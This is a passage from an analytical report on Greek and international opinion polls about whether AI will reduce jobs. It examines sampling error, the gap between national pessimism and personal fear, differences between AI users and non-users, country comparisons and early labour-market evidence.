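diaNEOsis explains both patterns by people's position in the labour market: those with a secure place in it see the gains in productivity, and those who feel insecure see the threat to jobs. This is plausible, but the question was about jobs in general, and a woman who answered "negative" may not have been thinking of her own job at all. Women had also used AI less often than men (59.8% against 70.5%), which could produce part of the same difference. As for education, Efsyn reported concern at every level in October, so any differences there are differences between worried groups.

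The age pattern was different in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, and that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic. One possible reason the middle-aged were the most pessimistic in Greece is that a bookkeeper who loses a job at 55 has little time to retrain before retirement and will find few employers willing to hire someone that age, but neither poll can confirm this.

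Only large differences between groups of workers are statistically significant, because only about 570 workers in the October sample know AI. The last column of the table below gives the smallest significant gap between two groups of the same size, using the 29% who fear for their job as the baseline. The table assumes that the 570 workers include equal numbers of men and women, that 16% of them don't state their income (as in the whole May sample) and that the rest divide evenly into five income bands.

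| Group of workers | People | Margin of error | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, or women | about 285 | ±5.3 points | 7.4 points |
| One income band | about 95 | ±9.1 points | 12.9 points |
| A group just large enough to escape diaNEOsis's asterisk | 60 | ±11.5 points | 16.2 points |
| Business owners | under 30 | over ±16 points | over 23 points |

If 35% of the lowest-paid workers and 25% of the best-paid feared for their jobs, the difference could still be due to chance. There are certainly too few business owners to support a conclusion. There are very probably too few farmers as well, and too few workers under 25, since many people of that age are still studying. Even the January results, which cover everyone who had heard of AI, may include too few unemployed people. If they made up 6% of the sample, there were about 67 of them, and their figure has a margin of error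 of 11 points either way.

### Why people are gloomier about the country than about themselves

The 75% and the 29% are compatible, because the first covers a net loss of jobs of any size and the second covers only a worker's own job within five years. If most of the pessimists expect a small loss, the 29% would be rather high and would need explaining.

A majority of workers expects AI to reduce the number of jobs, and many of them don't expect to lose their own. The answers of people without jobs, who are counted only in the 75% figure, therefore can't account for the gap. About 57% of the sample has a job. Even if everyone else expected a net loss, workers would still make up 32 of the 75 points, which means at least 56% of workers expect one.

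The January poll shows signs of this too. Metron Analysis asked AI users to describe AI as if it were a person, based on their own relationship with it, and allowed up to two answers. diaNEOsis reported that 58% said "assistant", while 4.1% said "replacement" and 2.6% "competitor". Among the same users, 79.3% agreed that AI makes them more efficient at work. The descriptions are only a rough measure of worry, since some of the users had no job and others may have seen AI as a possible replacement without ranking that among their top two answers. But the shares who chose "replacement" or "competitor" are far below the 70.3% who expected harm to jobs in general.

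The same gap appeared in surveys long before ChatGPT. *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Pew Research Center, 2016) reported that 65% of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work of humans within 50 years, yet 80% of American workers expected their own job to still exist in its current form by then. Both questions covered the same period, so a difference in time frame can't explain the gap, though it might in Greece. Any one worker could be right, but it is hard to see how machines could do much of the work while four in five jobs stayed as they were.

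Greek workers' views on AI may reflect a tendency psychologists have found more generally, which is to think misfortune is less likely to happen to oneself than to others. For *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked American students to compare their own chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were less likely than their classmates to suffer the misfortunes on the list, which included being fired from a job.

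Where people get their information may also matter, because it is easier to believe that AI can do a job you have never done. A hotel receptionist knows from experience how much of the job consists of calming down guests whose room isn't ready. The same receptionist learns about banks and call centres mostly from the news, which is more likely to cover 500 redundancies than 50 small firms that each hired someone.

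Another explanation is that many workers who feel safe really are safer. AI can't yet clean a hotel room or rewire a house. The Greek constitution protects permanent civil servants from dismissal for as long as their posts exist. Greece also has unusually many self-employed workers, who have no employer to dismiss them and are more likely to lose some customers to AI than to lose all their work at once. If AI seriously threatened the jobs of 40% of workers, and 60% of them were afraid compared with 8% of everyone else, the total share afraid would be 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 8%, or 28.8%. This is almost exactly the October result, and it doesn't require any self-deception.

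If the risk is uneven, most people can be right to think that they are safer than average. For example, if one worker in five has a 60% chance of losing their job to AI and the other four each have a 5% chance, the average risk is 16%, and four out of five workers are well below it.

The October figures fit both explanations. The view that workers are judging their own situation sensibly seems stronger for Greece, because it doesn't require anyone to be mistaken, although the American results make it likely that some optimism about oneself is mixed in. A breakdown by occupation would help to separate the two. If bookkeepers and call-centre staff are far more afraid than cleaners and electricians, workers are probably judging sensibly. If fear is about equally common in all these jobs, it has more to do with people's general mood.

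A more direct test would put two matching questions to the same workers: what percentage of today's jobs will AI eliminate within five years, and what is the chance that yours will be one of them? For a group that represents all workers, the average answer to the second question should equal the average answer to the first, because

expected share of jobs eliminated = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where n is the number of workers and each p is one worker's chance of losing their job to AI. If workers expected 20% of all jobs to go but put their own risk at 8% on average, they would be too gloomy about the country, too hopeful about themselves, or both.

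## Are people who use AI less worried about jobs?

Probably somewhat less, but a large majority of AI users in Greece still expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. As of early December, the October answers don't seem to be public separately for users and non-users, but the totals alone set a minimum. In May, diaNEOsis found that 69% of Greeks had used AI. Suppose that this was still true in October and that every non-user expected a net loss of jobs. Non-users would then supply 31 of the 75 points, and the other 44 would have to come from users:

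minimum share of pessimists among users = (75 − 31) / 69 ≈ 64%

If some non-users are not pessimistic, the share of pessimists among users is even higher. Users account for at least 44 of the 75 percentage points, or 59% of all pessimists. In January, 70% of those who had heard of AI expected it to harm jobs, and the same calculation gives a minimum of 57% of users who were pessimistic. Many Greeks therefore use AI and also expect it to harm jobs.

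### Why people might use a tool that they expect to cost jobs

One explanation is that AI can help each user while reducing the demand for workers overall. Workers in the euro area who use AI save a median of three hours a week, according to European Central Bank research reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). If 40 people in an office each work 40 hours a week and each save three, together they save 120 hours, or the work of three full-time employees. All 40 may like the tool, but the owner can now get the same work done with 37 people. The office keeps all its jobs only if it finds about 8% more work to do. If this explanation is right, users should be happier than non-users about their own work but about as pessimistic about the number of jobs.

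People may also adopt AI because they fear falling behind. A bookkeeper who thinks the firm will keep only the staff who can use AI has a good reason to learn it, even if they dislike it. In that case, users should be at least as worried as non-users. Vogiatzis cites a January result consistent with this explanation, in which 68.8% of respondents thought they couldn't avoid using the new tools, because these are part of modern life. Vogiatzis takes this as a sign that people treat AI as an ordinary part of their day, but a worker who felt pushed into using it could give the same answer.

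Using AI may change what people expect of it, which could make them either more or less worried about their jobs. A translator may worry more after watching a chatbot produce a decent draft in ten seconds, or less after spending an afternoon correcting legal terms it invented. Heavy users should then differ from occasional ones, but whether they worry more or less depends on how good AI is at their particular work.

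New users may differ from early ones. Suppose 60 people in a village of 100 use AI. Of these, 36 are pessimistic about jobs, as are 36 of the 40 non-users. Then ten non-users, eight of them pessimists, start to use AI, and nobody changes their mind about jobs.

| Imaginary village | Pessimists among users | Pessimists among non-users | Pessimists in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 36 of 60 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 72 of 100 |
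| After | 44 of 70 (63%) | 28 of 30 (93%) | 72 of 100 |

Pessimism has risen in both groups, although opinion in the village has not changed. The ten who started using AI were more pessimistic than the existing users but less pessimistic than the remaining non-users, so their move raised the level in both groups. A future diaNEOsis poll could easily show the same pattern, and a journalist might conclude from it that using AI makes people more pessimistic.

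More than one of these explanations can apply to the same worker. But only the fear of falling behind implies that users should be at least as worried as non-users about their own jobs, so it is the easiest to test.

### How users and non-users differ

The January poll has the most detailed comparison. Metron Analysis asked people who knew or had heard of AI how it would affect various human abilities, and diaNEOsis published the shares who expected a positive effect:

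| Ability, January 2026 | Users | Non-users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being efficient at work | 81% | 57% | 25 points |
| Solving complex problems | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Making difficult decisions | 64% | 38% | 26 points |
| Being creative | 56% | 38% | 18 points |
| Thinking critically | 40% | 29% | 11 points |
| Connecting emotionally with other people | 23% | 15% | 8 points |

Users were more hopeful than non-users about AI's effect on every ability the poll asked about, but only 40% of users expected it to be good for critical thinking. The gap between the two groups was widest for practical abilities, which users can judge from their own experience. Users seem to value AI for getting things done without believing that it improves people in general. The two groups were closer on regulation, where 88.5% of users and 94.3% of non-users wanted limits on AI.

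If the gap on jobs were as wide as the gap on efficiency, about 62% of users and 87% of non-users would have been pessimistic about jobs in January. Even with a gap that large, most users would expect harm. The real gap may be smaller, since users can observe efficiency at work but not the number of jobs in Greece. Only 52% of users in January had used AI for work, and people who use it only for other things, such as asking about a rash or a broken boiler, learn little about the future of employment.

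Focus Bari found the same combination of views in a nationwide survey this autumn. According to adieksodos.gr's *Focus Bari* (2026), the more Greeks use AI in their daily lives, the more they recognise its value, but they don't become less worried about work. They see it both as a way to improve their own professional prospects and as a threat to occupations, and quite a few think their own job is safer than others. This fits the idea that AI helps individuals while reducing demand for workers. It could also be because people are more hopeful about themselves than about everyone else, as the gap between the 75% and the 29% in the October poll suggests they may be.

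Focus Bari also found that people who use AI for work mostly do so on their own initiative, and that few have access to ChatGPT through their employer. This finding doesn't show whether they are keen on AI or afraid of being left behind.

### Daily users feel more secure

A better test of the fear of falling behind comes from PwC Greece's *Rewiring the future of work* (2026), which covers 838 workers in Greece and is part of a global survey from 2025. In the previous twelve months, 43% had used AI at work. That total consists of 10% who used generative AI daily, 14% who used it weekly and 19% who used it less often. PwC also asked how confident workers were about their job security over the next twelve months:

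| Use of generative AI | Very or extremely confident of job security |
|---|---|
| Non-users | 44% |
| Infrequent users | 52% |
| Daily users | 63% |

Only about 84 of the 838 respondents used AI daily, so the 19-point gap between daily users and non-users has a margin of error of about 11 points, but it is still too large to be due to chance. A survey by SurveyMonkey (2026) and the broadcaster CNBC found that workers' sense of job security also varies with how much they use AI in the United States.

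Daily AI users in Greece feel more secure in their jobs than other workers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear were the main reason for using AI. Some may still have started using it out of fear and felt safer once they had learned how. The question about job security also covered only one year and didn't mention AI. A worker could be confident of keeping a job for that year and still expect AI to eliminate a great many jobs by 2031.

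Other results from the same survey fit less well with the idea that using AI reassures people. Gen Z workers, the youngest, were the most worried about how AI may affect their work, and diaNEOsis's polls show that young people use AI the most. Senior executives and managers had the strongest positive and negative feelings.

The answers about entry-level jobs show how AI could help individual workers while reducing employment. Only 20% of managers in Greece expected AI to increase the number of entry-level jobs in their organisation, and a large proportion expected a reduction. Yet entry-level workers were 14 points more likely than other non-managers to expect AI to make their own job more secure. Both groups could be right, since a junior accountant who can do the work of two by using AI well may become hard to replace, while the firm stops hiring new juniors.

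PwC sells consulting, including advice to companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in good news about AI. That is more reason to doubt its summary of the survey than its figures. The report's overview describes "optimism about its potential greatly outweighing anxiety", but 42% of workers were excited about how AI may affect their work and 39% were worried, a difference that could be due to chance. More workers (50%) were curious, but curiosity isn't the same as optimism.

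### Why these surveys can't show that use causes optimism

Attitudes toward AI may instead influence whether people use it. Half of the non-users in January said they avoided AI because they wanted to remain "human", and 24% didn't trust AI platforms. These people stayed away because they were already negative about AI, which makes the remaining users look more hopeful even if using AI doesn't change anyone's opinion.

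Money may also explain both AI use and optimism about jobs, because richer Greeks use AI more and have less to fear from losing a job. PwC Greece found that 71% of workers without financial strain were confident about their job security, compared with 42% of those who struggle to pay their bills. That 29-point gap is wider than the one between daily AI users and non-users.

Money alone can't explain the difference between users and non-users, however. Suppose that AI use had no effect and that only a worker's finances mattered. For non-users to average 44%, almost none of them could be free of financial strain:

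42% + 0.07 × (71% − 42%) ≈ 44%

At most 7% of non-users would be financially comfortable, which isn't credible. (This assumes that workers who just about manage are at least as confident as those who can't pay their bills.) But other advantages go along with money. Among senior executives, 75% were optimistic about the future of their role, compared with 65% of managers and 45% of other workers. If daily users tend to be well-paid managers with a degree, these differences together could account for much of the 19 points. Testing this would require comparing users and non-users with similar pay, rank and education, which PwC's Greek report doesn't do.

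A larger sample wouldn't show which is the cause and which is the effect. Suppose a survey asked 26,000 people about their digital skills and their attitude to AI. If half had good skills, a difference of 1.2 points between the two halves would be statistically significant. But people with good digital skills may like AI because they can use it well, or they may have learned the skills because they like technology. A survey that interviews each person only once produces the same numbers in both cases, however many people it covers.

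Researchers could follow the same people over time to see whether their opinions change before or after they start using AI, but an experiment would be better. They could recruit non-users, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI subscription and some training, and ask everyone about jobs six months later. If using AI reduced pessimism from 70% to 65%, they would need about 1,400 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The total of 2,800 is more than twice the size of the October poll, and it would not be easy to find that many Greeks who have never used AI and are willing to start.

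### Interest, suspicion and the "panic cycle"

The pollster, Metron Analysis, interprets the January results as a mix of interest and suspicion. In the summary diaNEOsis published, it says people find AI interesting because it concerns them, and distrust it because of the intense debate over whether it is an opportunity or a threat. Among people who knew AI, 55% named interest as one of their feelings and 46% named wariness or suspicion.

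These two figures add up to barely more than 100%, so they could come from two groups that hardly overlap, one interested and the other suspicious. The evidence for mixed feelings is stronger on jobs, where the totals prove that most users are pessimistic. PwC's finding that managers have stronger feelings of both kinds also gives some support to the idea that feelings are mixed. If people's feelings about AI are still shallow, as Metron Analysis thinks, they could change quickly. But pessimism about jobs was at least as common in October as in January, as far as the two questions can be compared, even though the share of workers who had tried AI rose by about 10 points.

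Vogiatzis discusses a theory that predicts such fading. In 2018 Robert Atkinson, the president of an American technology think tank, presented a "panic cycle" to a California state commission studying AI and work. In Atkinson's cycle, the public at first trusts a new technology. As the technology spreads and experts make frightening predictions, alarm grows to a peak of hysteria. Then people gain their own experience with the technology, the fear subsides, and society absorbs it as it has absorbed others.

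Users are more positive than non-users about AI's effects on people's lives, as the May poll also found, which supports the theory. But the cycle has no timetable, so almost any level of worry fits some stage of it. A rise in pessimism next year would mean that Greece hasn't reached the peak, and a fall would mean that the peak has passed. The theory also assumes that fear is temporary and largely neglects the possibility that the people who expect job losses are right.

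Vogiatzis rejects the panic cycle as an explanation of the Greek results, arguing that if people feared AI only because they knew too little about it, 65% of them wouldn't already be using it. Vogiatzis thinks people instead judge AI by the problems they already live with, such as insecure work and incomes that don't keep up with productivity. On this view, using AI every day is consistent with expecting it to make those problems worse.

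The January poll offers some support. Fear of AI was more common in the lower-middle class (17.6%) than in the middle class (9.7%) or the upper class (10.9%), and the unemployed were among the most suspicious and fearful groups. Pensioners were too, although they have no jobs to lose. Their answers may have more to do with unfamiliarity. A quarter of non-users said they didn't know how to use AI, and this answer was more common among pensioners and people over 65. Some of the fear has causes other than work. Women were more than twice as likely as men to feel afraid of AI (16.6% against 7.1%), and Vogiatzis connects this partly with fake pornographic images and with software that discriminates against female job applicants.

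For workers, Vogiatzis's explanation seems stronger than the panic cycle because it accounts for AI users who remain pessimistic about jobs. It would be weaker if workers with secure, well-paid jobs were just as pessimistic as those on short contracts. The October poll asked workers about their own jobs, so breaking down those answers by income and type of employment could provide a first check.

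## Are Greeks more worried than people in other countries?

Greeks are more pessimistic than people in most other countries about AI's effect on the number of jobs, but Greek workers don't seem unusually afraid of losing their own. The best evidence is a survey of 37 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, published on 17 September as *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). A Euronews article published two days later, *Fear of AI job loss outweighs AI job creation excitement, study finds* (2026), is almost certainly about the same study.

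### One question in 37 countries

A Russian news site, APN, listed the most pessimistic countries in *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026) ("People around the world said what they expect from AI"):

| Country | Expect AI to reduce jobs | Expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 76% | 52% |
| South Korea | 76% | 54% |
| United States | 71% | 46% |
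| Greece | 68% | 42% |
| Canada | 61% | 41% |
| Britain | 61% | not listed |
| France | 60% | not listed |

Greece ranks fourth on this list and first among the European countries. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) also puts the United States third. If Pew interviewed about 1,000 people in each country other than the United States, Greece's 7-point lead over Britain and Canada is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 3-point gap between Greece and the United States could be due to chance.

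Pew Research Center (2026) published the exact wording of the question it asked Americans. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. People could also answer that it wouldn't make much difference or that they weren't sure. Pew varied the order of "more" and "fewer" so that neither had the advantage of always coming first.

The 75% in October could be partly due to the question, which had only two possible answers. Pew offered a middle answer and, assuming it did so in Greece too, still found 68%. The 7-point gap between the surveys is again too large to be chance. The wording, the online half of Metron Analysis's sample or a rise in pessimism during the year could each explain it. But a clear majority of Greeks apparently expects fewer jobs even when they can answer that little will change.

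Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to add jobs (27%) than to cut them (26%). Almost half of Nigerians gave neither answer. A country can rank as less pessimistic simply because more of its people are unsure. If nobody in Greece were unsure and 10% of Britons were, the 61% of Britons who expect fewer jobs would be 68% of those with an opinion, the same as in Greece.

### General attitudes to AI

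Greece stands out less on AI in general. According to APN, when Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, the most concerned countries were Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%). Greece isn't on that list. eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact* reported that Greece was among the more worried of the 25 countries in Pew's survey a year earlier.

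Five days after Pew, the polling company Gallup published a survey that seems to show the opposite. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in the West. Pew also covered 37 countries, but the surveys are separate, and someone who is optimistic about AI can still expect it to eliminate jobs, as many Greeks did in January.

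### American and British polls

The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 American adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March. Asked how advances in AI were likely to affect the number of job opportunities for people, 70% said they would decrease it, 7% said they would increase it and 18% said they would make little difference. Job opportunities are not quite the same as jobs. If firms stop hiring but dismiss nobody, a graduate looking for work has fewer opportunities straight away, while the number of jobs falls only slowly as people retire.

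The polls' dates matter more here than their wording. The share of Americans expecting a decrease rose from 56% in April 2025 to Quinnipiac's 70% eleven months later. At that pace it would have reached 79% by October, above the Greek figure of 75%. Pew's American series rose more slowly, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. An American poll taken in the same month as the Greek one could easily have found between 70% and 80%, so the 5-point gap between Quinnipiac's figure and the Greek one doesn't show that Greeks are more pessimistic than Americans. For the same reason, the 2024 survey of 11 countries by Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, is now mainly of historical interest.

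The British question looks closest to the Greek one, but its wording was stronger. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the pollster Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over between 16 and 22 April. Of these, 57% chose the statement "AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment". Another 17% thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, and 26% didn't know.

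Neither British statement suits a person who expects AI to eliminate slightly more jobs than it creates. In the Greek poll, that person would be among the three in four who expect a net loss. In the British poll, they had to overstate their view, pick the optimistic statement or say that they didn't know. The 57% therefore probably underestimates how many Britons expect a net loss. King's own overview leaves out the word "far" and the mention of unemployment. It reports that six in ten think AI "will eliminate more jobs than it creates", which makes the result look more comparable with the Greek one than it is.

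Among Britons who gave an opinion, 77% chose the pessimistic statement (57% out of 74%). If Metron Analysis didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, as it didn't in January and May, 77% may be the fairer figure to compare with Greece's 75%. That would mean Britain is at least as pessimistic as Greece, which contradicts Pew. Pew's comparison is still better, because it doesn't depend on guesses about how people would have answered a different question.

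British employers were much less gloomy. Of 506 senior decision-makers in firms with more than ten staff, 49% expected AI to create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, and 37% expected it to eliminate far more than it creates. They may know more than other people about hiring plans, but a manager who expects to hire at one firm isn't necessarily a good judge of jobs across the country.

YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covers nine countries and uses wording close to the Greek poll's. In most of them, a majority said that AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates. The survey didn't include Greece, but its finding that English-speaking countries are more negative makes Greece's position in Pew's list more striking, since four of the six other countries there are English-speaking.

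### Worry about one's own job

In Greece, 29% of workers who know AI feared that their job would disappear within five years. The Quinnipiac University Poll found almost the same in the United States, where 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. In both countries, far more people expect fewer jobs in general than fear for their own, with a gap of 46 percentage points in Greece and 40 in the United States.

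The figure may be higher worldwide. The Gallup International Association, which is unrelated to Gallup, surveyed more than 60,000 people in 61 countries between October 2025 and January 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*, 36% were worried that AI could replace their job, 46% weren't, and 14% were outside the workforce. Excluding those outside the workforce, the worried share is 36 out of 86, or 42%.

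Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes a similar question that the pollster Ipsos asked in 30 countries in spring 2025. Greece wasn't one of them. About 11% of respondents thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, and roughly a quarter thought it somewhat likely. Together these groups make up about 37%, which is higher than the Greek 29%. But people can think something is "somewhat likely" without fearing it, so the comparison shows only that Greek workers aren't obviously more afraid than others.

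The European Central Bank's survey of euro area workers can't settle the question either. Its best-known result, that 44% use AI at least once a week, doesn't measure worry. Newpost reported that users said they got more and better work done, but that checking the AI's answers limited the time they saved. *Η AI αλλάζει την ευρωπαϊκή αγορά εργασίας* (2026), an article on the Greek news site Lykavitos.gr, reported that the workers were also worried about jobs, prices and the security of their data, but people can worry about jobs without expecting a net loss.

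The table shows which of these results can stand beside the October one.

| Survey | People asked | Question | Result | Comparable with October? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October poll | 1,101 in Greece | Will AI eliminate more jobs than it creates? (exact wording unknown) | 75% yes | – |
| Lippert | Greek part of a 37-country survey | Will AI lead to more jobs or fewer? | 68% fewer | Yes |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June | The same, over the next 20 years | 71% fewer, 5% more | Yes |
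| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,397 US adults, 19–23 March | Will AI decrease or increase job opportunities? | 70% decrease, 7% increase | Roughly |
| King's College London | 2,000 people in the UK, 16–22 April | Will AI eliminate *far* more jobs and cause widespread unemployment, or create at least as many? | 57% far more eliminated, 17% at least as many created | Only in part |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 800 employed US adults, 19–23 March | Are you concerned that AI may make your job obsolete? | 30% concerned | No, own job |
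| The Express Tribune | Over 60,000 people in 61 countries, October 2025–January 2026 | Are you worried that AI could replace your job? | 36% worried | No, own job |
| European Central Bank | Euro area workers, reported in November | How often do you use AI? | 44% at least weekly | No, use |

Stanford HAI's report lists South Korea among the countries where, in 2025, more than 60% of people expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. A year later, Pew found that 76% of South Koreans expected fewer jobs. Opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the Stanford figure calls for caution. Readers can't check it against the chart printed with the passage, which is about whether governments should put innovation or regulation first.

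### Why Greece might be more pessimistic

The most obvious explanation is the memory of mass unemployment. More than a quarter of the Greek workforce was out of work in 2013, and people who saw that may find it easier to imagine it happening again. The age pattern partly fits this explanation. In January, diaNEOsis singled out people aged 40 to 64 as more pessimistic. They were 27 to 51 in the worst year of the crisis, when many had careers to lose or mortgages to pay. In most countries, by contrast, young people are more likely than older people to expect AI to destroy jobs, as APN reported from Pew's survey. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share was 81% among Generation Z and 57% among people born before 1946.

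But unemployment in 2013 was highest among people under 25, at nearly 60%. They are now between about 28 and 37, and diaNEOsis didn't name them among the most pessimistic. Other countries don't fit this explanation well either. Spain's unemployment rate also passed 25%, yet YouGov found that the group of countries that includes Spain was less negative about AI than the English-speaking countries. Australia went almost thirty years without a recession before the pandemic and is tied for first place in Pew's list. People can therefore be pessimistic about AI without a bad memory of unemployment, and judging by Spain, such a memory isn't enough to make them pessimistic.

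Low trust in institutions might matter because people who distrust the government and large companies won't expect either to share the gains from AI. Stanford HAI reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, where people are also more hopeful about AI and jobs. In Britain, 59% of the public and 51% of employers thought that companies would spend their savings from AI on more AI rather than on hiring people for new roles.

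Distrust may be part of a pessimism that Greece shares with other countries, but it explains little of what is particular to Greece. If it were the main reason for Greece's position, Greeks should stand out at least as much on inequality as on jobs. But Greece is 7 points ahead of Canada on job losses and only 1 point ahead on a wider gap between rich and poor.

Weaker digital skills are the least convincing explanation, because South Korea and the United States are among the world's most digitally advanced countries and are at least as pessimistic as Greece. Skills and education may still matter within a country. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) mentions a European Commission survey in which less-educated, younger and lower-income workers were among the most afraid that AI would displace them. The British results show a moderate difference,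 with 63% of university students who chose one of the two statements pessimistic about jobs, compared with 77% of the general public.

A difference of that size within countries can't produce a large difference between countries. Suppose people with weak digital skills are 20 percentage points more likely than others to expect job losses. For skills alone to put Greece 7 points above Britain, the share of people with weak skills would have to be 35 points higher in Greece (0.20 × 35 = 7). The actual difference is much smaller.

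It's also unlikely that Greeks have simply heard more alarming news about AI. APN names nine countries, including Japan, Germany and Italy, where more than half of the respondents said they had heard or read a lot about AI. Greece and South Korea are not among them.

The memory of the crisis seems the strongest of these explanations, mostly because it is the only one the Greek age pattern partly supports. A pollster could test it by asking people whether they or someone in their household lost a job between 2009 and 2015. If the explanation is right, people who answer yes should be more pessimistic about AI than people of the same age, education and current income who answer no.

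## Does evidence from labour markets support the expectation?

The evidence supports the expectation only in part. Studies from 2026 suggest that AI may be reducing the hiring of young people in some office occupations, but they don't show that it has reduced the total number of jobs in any country. In Greece, employment has grown since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A net loss of jobs could still come later.

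### How a technology changes the number of jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe three effects of automation on the demand for workers. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which reduces demand. Machines also lower costs, so firms can cut prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that remain. And new technology creates tasks that nobody did before, such as maintaining websites. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes a similar conflict between replacing workers and raising demand for them, and concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect.

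Suppose a firm with 100 workers prepares tax returns, and AI saves 20% of their hours. Eighty people can now do the same work. To keep all 100, the firm must produce 100/80 = 1.25 times as much as before, which is growth of 25%. If s is the share of hours saved, the general rule is

growth needed = s / (1 − s)

| Hours saved | Workers needed for the same output | Growth needed to keep all 100 |
|---|---|---|
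| 10% | 90 | 11% |
| 20% | 80 | 25% |
| 50% | 50 | 100% |
| 80% | 20 | 400% |

Whether the firm can grow by 25% depends on how much more its customers buy when prices fall. If wages are 60% of its costs and the AI costs next to nothing, the firm can cut its prices by 12%. If each 1% price cut brings in 1% more work, output rises by 12% and the firm needs about 90 people. To keep all 100, each 1% cut would have to bring in about 2% more work. That is unlikely for tax returns, since most people need only one a year. It is easier to imagine for translation, where a lower price might persuade a small hotel to have its website translated into six more languages.

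New tasks, perhaps checking the AI's work, might add three jobs at the tax firm and bring the total to 93. The firm's customers will also spend some of their savings elsewhere, which creates jobs that are hard to trace to AI.

The firm may not have to dismiss anyone. If ten of its 100 employees retire or leave for other jobs in a year, it can shrink to 90 by not replacing them. The people who lose out are those it would otherwise have hired, many of them young. Redundancy figures don't include them, which is why several recent studies look at hiring.

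### What is known about Greece

Greek employment has recovered from 3.5 million in 2013, the low point of the debt crisis, to about 4.3 million, and unemployment had fallen below 10% by 2025. Employment has grown by more than 100,000 since 2022, but the recovery began long before ChatGPT and owes a lot to tourism and construction. That growth could easily hide a loss of 43,000 jobs to AI, or 1% of the total. In June the news site iefimerida (2026) said it was still an open question whether AI had begun to remove Greek jobs.

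Another approach is to estimate exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Greek newspapers often use international estimates. Protothema's *Artificial Intelligence*, for example, cites the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will affect 40% of jobs worldwide. It also cites an estimate by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that automation puts 14% of its members' jobs directly at risk and will significantly change another 32%. In Greece, 40% of jobs would be about 1.7 million, and 14% would be about 600,000.

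Neither number is a forecast for Greece. The IMF gave a higher figure for advanced economies, about 60%, because they have more office work, and it expected about half of the exposed jobs to benefit from AI. The OECD's percentages date from before ChatGPT, when researchers thought automation mainly threatened people with few qualifications. A highly exposed job won't necessarily disappear. A lawyer, for example, can use the time saved to take on more clients.

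More Greek employers report gains from AI than expect to cut staff. HuffPost Greece (2026) reported in July on a survey by the staffing company ManpowerGroup for the third quarter of 2026, in which 53% of employers said that AI tools had already improved productivity in their organisation and 50% saw similar benefits from automating processes. The article's AI-generated summary adds that 19% expected to cut staff because of economic pressure and restructuring. That restructuring could involve new software, so AI may still play a part in the cuts. The 19% also doesn't account for employers who expected to hire. The article raises the possibility that firms will use AI as a pretext for cuts they wanted to make anyway, in which case employers' explanations would overstate its effect.

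Greece has good data for detecting a fall in hiring, because private employers must report every hiring and departure to the labour ministry's ERGANI system. Researchers could sort those records by occupation and check whether firms have cut back more on young translators and bookkeepers than on young cooks. No such study seems to exist yet. The closest Greek evidence is the PwC survey, in which few managers expected AI to add entry-level jobs.

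Several features of the Greek economy make any effect of AI on jobs smaller or harder to see. About one worker in ten has a job in a hotel, restaurant or café, where AI can answer booking requests but can't serve food. A good tourist season can also add more jobs than AI removes in offices, though few of those jobs would suit a bookkeeper who lost theirs.

Small firms can't easily turn saved hours into job cuts. An office with two clerks that saves 20% of their time has saved 0.4 of a clerk. It will probably keep both and may put off hiring a third. About a quarter of Greek workers are self-employed. A freelance translator who loses half their customers still counts as employed, since official statistics include anyone who worked at least one hour in the week. If AI harms the self-employed, their incomes will fall well before the number of jobs does.

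### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best foreign evidence compares young people in occupations more and less exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this for the United States with payroll records from ADP, a company that handles wages for other firms. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), published by the Banque de France, the central bank, on 8 October, uses official records of hires and departures. Statistics Canada used its labour force survey, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

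| Country and age group | Measure | More exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Number employed | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate | −6% (from 3.2% to 3.0%) | −18% (from 4.0% to 3.3%) |

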